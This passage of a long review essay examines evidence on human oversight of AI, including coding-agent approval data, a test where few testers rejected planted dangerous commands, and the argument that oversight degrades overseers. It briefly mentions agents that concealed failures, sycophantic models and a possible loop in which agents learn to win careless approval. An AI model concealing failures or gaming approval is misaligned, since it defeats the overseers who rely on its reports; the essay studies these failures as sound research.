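Unaided students were much better than the court at spotting these defects, perhaps because they had more time and an explicit checklist. A court could provide a checklist without any AI. When reviewers have only four minutes, the assistant might help more, or reviewers might simply approve whatever it recommends. Finding out which would require a trial with court staff working at their normal pace.

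### Consultants and a boundary drawn in 2023

In the best-known experiment on office work, AI helped professionals with some tasks and made their work worse on another. Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described it in the 2023 working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

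About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, all part of developing and marketing an idea for a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The weaker consultants improved most.

The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. A spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but interview notes showed that the obvious reading was wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. The introduction may have made them more confident in the tool without helping them spot its mistake.

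Both comparisons are between consultants with and without AI, so the gains on the shoe tasks show augmentation, not synergy. The loss comes from one task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would probably fail at it. This result shows what can happen when an AI is wrong, but not how often that happens in consulting.

Today's models would probably solve the brand problem, so this experiment is a poor guide to which tasks are safe to delegate now. Its results still allow a rough estimate of how much a better model would help. Consultants working alone were correct about 84% of the time, while those with GPT-4 averaged about 65%, as if 23% of them had adopted its wrong answer regardless of what they would have concluded alone. If the same share had followed a model that was always right, about 88% would have succeeded, only 4 points more than without AI. If consultants follow an AI equally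 often whether it is right or wrong, it improves their results only when it is right more often than they are.

Stronger models meet that standard on more and more tasks, and on those tasks even careless reliance improves results. But users also find it harder to tell where the models still fall short. A consultant in 2023 could learn within a day that GPT-4 struggled with certain problems. Someone whose AI fails on one task in a hundred may use it for months without seeing an error, and will have little idea which tasks to check.

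### Overriding advice and dividing the cases

These trials used different arrangements for sharing the work, so it is tempting to credit the arrangement for the results.

| Trial | What the AI did | What people could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Answered questions | Decide every case | No clear gain |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Reviewed notes and gave alerts | Decide every case | Better notes, no clear change in patients' health |
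| Agarwal and colleagues | Gave probabilities | Decide every case | No average gain |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Recommended bail or release | Decide every case | No clear gain |
| Worledge and colleagues | Gave recommendations with quotations | Decide every case | More accurate and faster |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Drafted and analysed | Decide what to submit | Large gains on some tasks, a loss on another |
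| Gommers and colleagues | Chose the number of readers and marked scans | Read every scan | More cancers found with fewer readings |

MASAI, the only trial that divided the work, had one of the best results, which fits the earlier laboratory evidence for letting the AI allocate cases. But a radiologist still read every scan and could disagree with the AI about any of them. The AI decided only which scans were worth a second opinion. Agarwal and colleagues' results, which favour fully automating some cases, are calculations of what would happen, not findings from a trial in a working clinic.

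People were free to override the AI in every trial, so that freedom doesn't explain the results either. How easily they could check the advice fits the results somewhat better. A law student can compare a quotation with the page it came from in seconds, and a consultant can see whether a marketing slogan is any good. A judge can't check a prediction about someone's future, and a radiologist who sees only a probability can't tell what it is based on. The Kenyan trial fits less well, because clinicians could often have checked the advice by examining the patient again, though they had a median of 11 minutes for the whole consultation.

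Dividing cases by AI score can make the remaining checks harder. In the study that compared versions of a screening AI, the older version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening. If the same was true in MASAI, a radiologist reading the lower-scoring scans alone would find only about one cancer in every thousand scans. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is that rare. MASAI provides no direct evidence that it would be safe to let the AI clear those scans by itself, though a hospital might be tempted to do so.

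## Usage records and surveys of people working with AI

In a trial, researchers choose the task and the AI, and participants usually know they are being studied. Usage records show what people habitually do with AI in their own work. But they seldom show whether the AI was right or what the person would have done without it, so they can't establish augmentation or synergy. Surveys have the same two gaps and also depend on what people notice and will admit, but they let researchers ask about people's reasons, which records don't show.

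AI companies hold most of the records. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Eileen Guo reports researchers' complaint that the companies release only the data they want others to see. In a recent pilot, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, let three outside groups write questions about how people use it. Claude answered each group's questions by analyzing roughly 250,000 conversations. Stanford's group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. More than half of the conversations involved delegating a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo.

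Most of these people were directing the AI, but someone can specify exactly what they want in a legal letter without knowing whether Claude got the law right. The researchers also saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The sample also left out business accounts, so it provides little evidence about supervised work inside companies.

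### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Experiments can also produce usage records. The Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked on the brand problem with GPT-4 left nearly 5,000 exchanges with it. In a 2025 working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues sorted 244 of these consultants into three styles of working. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, by four of the same researchers (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), describes the styles by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it.

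| Style | Share | What to do | How to do it | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Person | Largely the AI | Used the AI at every step, challenged its answers and asked it to check them |
| Centaurs | 14% | Person | Person | Asked for background, methods or polishing, and did the analysis themselves |
| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Gave it all the data at once and took what came back |

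*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant it classes as a "centaur," who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Of the consultants it classes as "self-automators," 44% (about 12% of all the consultants) changed nothing in the AI's output. The other self-automators made only superficial edits, even though they knew that researchers would evaluate their work.

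Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Cyborgs talked with the AI most, but some still accepted a wrong answer because the AI confidently defended it when they asked it to check.

These results don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. The consultants chose their own styles, and those who already understood the problem may have needed less help. The brand problem was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, which favoured anyone who relied on GPT-4 less. Self-automators might do best on a problem that the AI usually solves and consultants usually don't. With only about 34 centaurs, an accuracy rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

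Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators did neither. The finding is plausible, since people rarely learn much from work they hand over, but one task is too short to show a lasting change in expertise.

The researchers' warning to employers is better supported. A company's acceptance figures can look identical for a self-automator who accepts the AI's first answer and a cyborg who accepts its tenth after a long argument.

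### How people supervise coding agents

The fullest records of people supervising AI come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected its first figures, the agent asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

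Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject 3% of prompts, and rejecting prompts at random at that rate would stop 3% of dangerous commands, so testers late in a session did little better than random rejection.

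The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The drop may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most prompts. But real users could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous commands.

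Other companies have published less. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. The figure doesn't measure how well people decide when the tool asks them to.

Independent records show users taking a more active role. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, usually by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. An approval rate does not capture any of this, because the pushback comes after the agent has acted.

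Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but in the Stanford data it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Both findings could be right, since the developers in the Stanford sample were early adopters working on public projects, but the difference shows why one company's data shouldn't settle the question.

### Complacency or a better way to supervise?

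Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy, in which new users check every step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The way people divide decisions with the agent gives this some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. If people care mainly about the first kind, it makes sense for them to scrutinise plans and approve commands with little checking.

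People who knew more about the task also handed over more of it. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. This is what one would expect if experts were delegating on good information. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. Nor could it tell from a transcript whether the code failed a month later.

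More interruptions don't necessarily mean better monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's. Even if every interruption caught a real error, the new user, interrupting 5% of turns, would catch half the errors, and the experienced user, interrupting 9%, would catch slightly less than half. Many interruptions don't catch errors, though. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

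In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. For at least one kind, 64% often did so, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. These approvals are risky even when developers review the code, because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

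Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. If these developers were moving sensibly from approval to monitoring, they should have protected themselves in other ways. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what the agent had done. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and security work explained 2%.

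Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. (All of this rests on what developers said about themselves, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and likely bots.)

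Both readings may be right, but about different errors. Developers in the survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem fairly good at noticing when an agent isn't doing what they asked, and much worse at noticing when it is doing something unsafe.

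In the Stanford records, users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote all the code. But when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, an automatic scanner flagged 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent wrote it together and 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, and not all of a scanner's warnings are real flaws. Baumann and colleagues also found that users kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything (65% against 56%), which they say could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

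Giving up step-by-step approval may therefore reduce safety only slightly, because the approvals were stopping so few dangerous commands. Monitoring can replace approval for mistakes that unfold slowly or that someone can undo, but a command that wipes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from business and developer traffic to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, and those are the ones worth a person's full attention.

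### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Bainbridge argued that watching a machine erodes the skills needed to take over from it. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent keeps asking for approval and produces more plans, commands and reasoning than anyone can follow.
2. Users tire and fall back on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
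3. They practise the underlying task less, so they lose the knowledge they would need to spot a fault.
4. Developers may treat quick approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent. It then learns to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which makes careful review less likely still.

The first two steps have the best evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on developers who use agents, along with decades of work on attention and automation. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. Developers also report that supervision is tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

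The third step relies on evidence about a different activity. The studies of skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues cite mostly involve people who used AI to do a task, such as doctors performing colonoscopies or people writing essays. They don't test how well people catch errors before and after a period of supervising agents. We might reasonably expect supervisors to lose skills too, but supervision might also build skills, since someone who reads and corrects an agent's code every day gets more practice than someone who accepts it unread.

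The fourth step is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop. They have evidence for parts of it, including studies in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily, and others in which agents concealed their failures. They don't show that training made a deployed agent better at winning careless approval. Whether that happens depends on how much developers rely on user approval as a training signal and whether they check it against anything else.

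To prevent this decline, Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the agents and the workplace:

- Agents should slow people down at important moments, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind before they approve.
- Agents should finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, so that people make fewer and larger decisions.
- Employers should watch for signs of fading attention, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, and test reviewers with planted errors.
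- Workers should regularly do the task without AI and learn what kinds of error to expect from it.
- Employers should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and share out long periods of supervision.
- Overseers should have the right expertise, and should not benefit from approving the output.

The second proposal fits the usage records best, since people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions. It also limits the first, because adding a question to every approval would worsen the excess of prompts. Signs of fading attention are hard to interpret. As with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings, a reviewer who speeds up may have stopped reading or learned what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring these signs is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

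They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The usage records suggest that people do adapt, since experienced users supervise differently from new ones. But the records don't show that people adapt well, particularly to dangers they rarely see.

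Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But they argue that an explanation only helps someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it, and that no display can fix an exhausting schedule. The earlier experiments support their argument, since explanations did little to improve accuracy.

The last objection is that people won't need to oversee AI once its goals match ours. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on if tired people supply them. That is a good answer for today's agents, but it doesn't address the more modest objection that, for many routine actions, an automated check may already be more reliable than a person who approves nearly everything.

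### What workers and companies report

In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, as Wu and colleagues note. Confidence may make people careless, or people may be more confident on tasks where the AI is reliable and sensibly spend less effort on them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, or rule out that people who dislike checking convince themselves that the AI is trustworthy.

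Interviews can reveal why people at work skip checks. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies in industries such as healthcare, insurance and manufacturing. The companies mostly used generative AI to speed up tedious bottlenecks, to let one person draw on several kinds of expertise, or to help beginners learn faster. The last two uses are riskier for judgement because they give people work that they may not know enough to check. The researchers conclude that users still need enough expertise to scrutinise what the AI produces.

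They also describe a problem of incentives, much like the one in Huang and colleagues' model. A worker can use AI to produce something that looks impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding, and someone else may suffer the consequences. MIT suggests that employers hold workers accountable for what they submit, and that they plant errors and reward workers who catch them. It also recommends keeping teams even where one person with AI could do the work, because colleagues mentor each other and build trust. These lessons come from early experiments at leading companies, and interviews can't show whether firms that follow them make better decisions.

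Workers' own accounts of how AI has affected their judgement can't settle the matter either, because people are often wrong even about things they could easily measure. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, though they had taken 19% longer. In another study they cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

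Judgement is harder to assess than speed because the errors that matter most are the ones people don't notice. Suppose two analysts each say they catch about three AI mistakes a month. If the AI made four mistakes in the first analyst's work and 30 in the second's, the first caught 75% and the second caught 10%. Neither knows how many they missed, so both can answer honestly and feel equally vigilant. An analyst who became less attentive would notice fewer mistakes and might report that the AI had become more reliable.

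Reports of thinking less are just as ambiguous. Someone who stops double-checking a calculator thinks less about arithmetic without making more mistakes, but someone who stops double-checking a chatbot's legal citations may cite a case that doesn't exist. Both would give the same answer to a survey question about effort, and only checking their work against the right answers would tell them apart.

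## Studies of what people can do afterwards without AI

An organisation's results can improve while its reviewers get worse at their job. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 files right and a reviewer catches five of its ten errors, so 95 files end up right. A year later, a better model gets 96 right, and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches one of its four errors. The number of files that end up right has risen to 97, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 25%.

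People who can no longer do a task may be unable to check an AI that does it for them. Researchers therefore measure *unaided performance*, or how well people do the task once they no longer have the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites earlier research on automated cockpits, in which pilots got worse at skills they rarely practised, especially mental ones like navigating and remembering procedures.

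### Learning less is not the same as losing a skill

A low unaided score can mean that people learned less or that they lost skill they already had. Suppose two groups of trainees both start at 50%. One practises alone and reaches 70%, and the other practises with an AI and reaches 60%. The second group learned less but still improved. *Deskilling* means falling below one's own earlier level, say from 50% to 45%. Researchers can't distinguish the two from final scores alone, and Trattner warns against reading a gap between groups as a loss of skill.

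People who perform worse once AI is taken away haven't necessarily lost any skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after losing access to it. Wiles and colleagues, who studied these consultants, described AI's effect on them as an "exoskeleton". The comparison suggests that, without AI, the consultants were no less capable than before they started using it.

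Trattner recommends testing people on new problems, without AI, some time after they practised with it, and comparing them with people who practised alone and people who didn't practise. Few studies do all of this.

### A chatbot that gave answers and one that gave hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions. Pupils practised maths they had already covered in class, then worked without AI. During practice, some had only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

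The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. Once the AI was gone, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but it didn't produce a gain afterwards comparable to the one in practice. Judging by practice grades alone, a teacher would have thought the pupils with textbooks were learning least.

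Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". The experiment is good evidence that an AI's design affects how much people learn, because the researchers chose at random who got which version. It is weaker evidence that withholding answers helped, because the tutor also had the teachers' hints.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

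Programmers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the others. Shen and Tamkin and Anthropic both give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15%. The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest for debugging, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

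Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
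| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the best scorers may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The groups are also very small, and results from two people can't show that generating code first is the best way to learn.

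Members of the top group worked almost exactly like those who had the AI write everything, except that they then asked about the code. A manager couldn't have told the two groups apart by looking at their finished programs. The bottom group talked to the AI a great deal but learned the least.

### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked at effort as well as accuracy. In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had each solution. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

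Those figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Between this rule and an attention check, they excluded 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI. Suppose the AI group contained as many people who would have failed without help, and those people solved none of the final problems. The rest of the group would then have averaged about 75%, and in that extreme case the gap in accuracy would disappear.

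The second experiment fixed this by testing all 667 participants before anyone had AI. The gap in accuracy shrank to 6 points, with people who had used AI getting 71% right and the others 77%. Those who had used AI skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension. Those who lost the AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. So the experiments give good evidence that accuracy drops, but mixed evidence that people give up more.

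How people had used the AI seemed to matter in the second experiment:

| Group | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Said they didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | – | 77% | 7% |

These comparisons need care. In the third row, people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than people who never had it, though both groups had worked alone. Ignoring the AI can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on the easy first test didn't differ significantly. The control group must have contained similar people. If we allow for them and assume that asking for hints made no difference, asking for answers lowered scores by about 10 points, not the apparent 12.

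Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, so the effect is unlikely to be deskilling in the usual sense. People may have missed out on practice, or they may not have felt like working once the help was gone. They were paid the same whether or not they tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

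### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards (the others averaged 56.3%). A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though that gap may be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI that week.

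Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. They found no cheating a week later.

The gains lasted for students who used the AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. But the second group made up only 9% of AI users, fewer than ten students. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so harm is not the usual result, though many of those studies tested specially designed tutors.

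The results may differ because the participants had different goals. These undergraduates knew that their main task was to learn, and correct test answers earned them lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin's programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they probably put less effort into understanding the library.

Another factor is time. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and both spent about as long on the task, so students with AI could spend the time they saved on writing on reading instead. At home they might finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that since the arrival of generative AI, students have got faster at maths problems that AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. They also remembered less in later supervised tests. The study infers AI use from this pattern instead of assigning it, so other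 changes between year groups could have contributed. Trattner describes similar results from another non-randomised study, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. Their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell after they took up AI.

An AI could therefore teach people more per hour and still leave them knowing less, if they study for fewer hours.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

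All of these people were learning or practising something. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI makes experts lose a skill they already have. The study included 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

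The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This is the best-known evidence of deskilling from AI, but nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or go without it, and other things changed at the same time:

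- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the patients could have differed in other ways.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to come down anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean.
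- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

Another reason for doubt is that detection with the AI was 25.3% in the second period, lower than the rate without AI in the first. Randomised trials suggest that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 points. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, there may have been less to find, or the gap may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors worse on the days without it.

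If the loss was real, it mostly involved less serious growths. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

Two later studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as at the start.

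Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. That is possible, but the doctors in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) were also still using AI. Half the rooms at one Japanese centre had AI, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline over three years. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies but wasn't randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

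The Norwegian and Polish results also conflict less than they seem to. After using AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors had 7% lower odds of finding a polyp (plausible range: 24% lower to 12% higher). In Poland, the odds were 31% lower (range: 11% to 47% lower). A true drop of about 15% or 20% would fit both results. The Norwegian study also excluded the smallest polyps, which may be the ones that inattentive doctors miss.

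AI may even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, deskilling in endoscopy is plausible, but nobody has established that it happens.

### Time with the AI, kind of help and timing of the test

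| Study | Time with AI | What the AI gave | When researchers tested people | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Four class sessions | Answers on request | After practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Four class sessions | Hints | After practice | Little or no loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Code or explanations | Straight after | 15 points lower |
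| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | About 10 minutes | Answers or hints | Straight after | 6 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Text or explanations | Straight after, then a week later | 7, then 4 points higher |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | Marks on the screen | While still using AI on other days | 6 points lower |
| Okumura and colleagues | Up to three years | Marks on the screen | While still using AI in other rooms | No decline |
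| Pedersen and colleagues | At least 100 colonoscopies for most doctors | Marks on the screen | After removing the AI | No clear change |

The first five rows are about learning or practice, and the last three are about losing an established skill. The fraction experiments may show only a temporary drop in effort. The Polish study might too, if doctors who expect AI help on some days look less carefully on days without it.

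In these studies, people who used AI for longer did not lose more skill, but this is only weak evidence that long-term use is harmless. The longest users were experienced doctors whose AI only pointed things out during colonoscopies. They still steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, so they kept practising most of the skill. Someone who has a chatbot write every report may get no practice at all, and none of the randomised studies here followed such people for months.

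The kind of help people got fits the results better. People who asked for explanations or hints did about as well as people without AI, or better, and people who asked for answers usually did worse. But only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of help. In the other studies, people chose it themselves, as the self-automating consultants did.

Only Contractor and Reyes tested the same people again after a week, and by then about half the gain had gone. Losses might shrink in the same way. Researchers could separate lost skill from lost effort by testing people a week later and paying them for correct answers. If the gap disappeared, it would have been due to lost effort.

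### When lost skill matters

Losing a skill matters little if the AI is reliable and always available. Few people now need to do long division on paper, for example, and protecting that skill would be a poor reason to ban calculators. Suppose the percentages from the Turkish school applied to a job, so that a worker did 48% better with the chatbot and 17% worse without it. The worker would have to be without the chatbot nearly three-quarters of the time before the loss outweighed the help. This is a rough illustration, since practice problems and exams aren't the same thing.

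Losing skill matters far more when the person is responsible for catching the AI's errors. They need the skill when the AI is wrong, so constant access to the AI doesn't help. A programmer who can't debug Trio code won't find the fault in an agent's Trio code, even if the agent rarely makes one. Some checks need less skill than the task itself, such as comparing a quotation with its source, so employers should ask what the checker needs to know. None of these studies measured whether people who lost skill also became worse at catching an AI's errors, though Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest.

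Beginners are probably at greater risk than experts. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers didn't. But Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of their gains from using AI in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), in which people worked on a business problem with or without AI and then had to explain its root cause to an imaginary boss without AI.

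Today's senior reviewers mostly learned their work before AI could do it for them. If their juniors hand the same tasks to AI from the start, the juniors will never develop the skill. The firm may not notice until the seniors retire, because no individual's skill will have declined.

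## Cases of human review in name only, and what the law asks of reviewers

A reviewer with the skill to catch an AI's errors also needs to see the case, have time to read it and be free to reject the output. Some organisations have reportedly given reviewers little of this and still called the process human review. In other cases, reviewers had everything they needed but didn't check the output.

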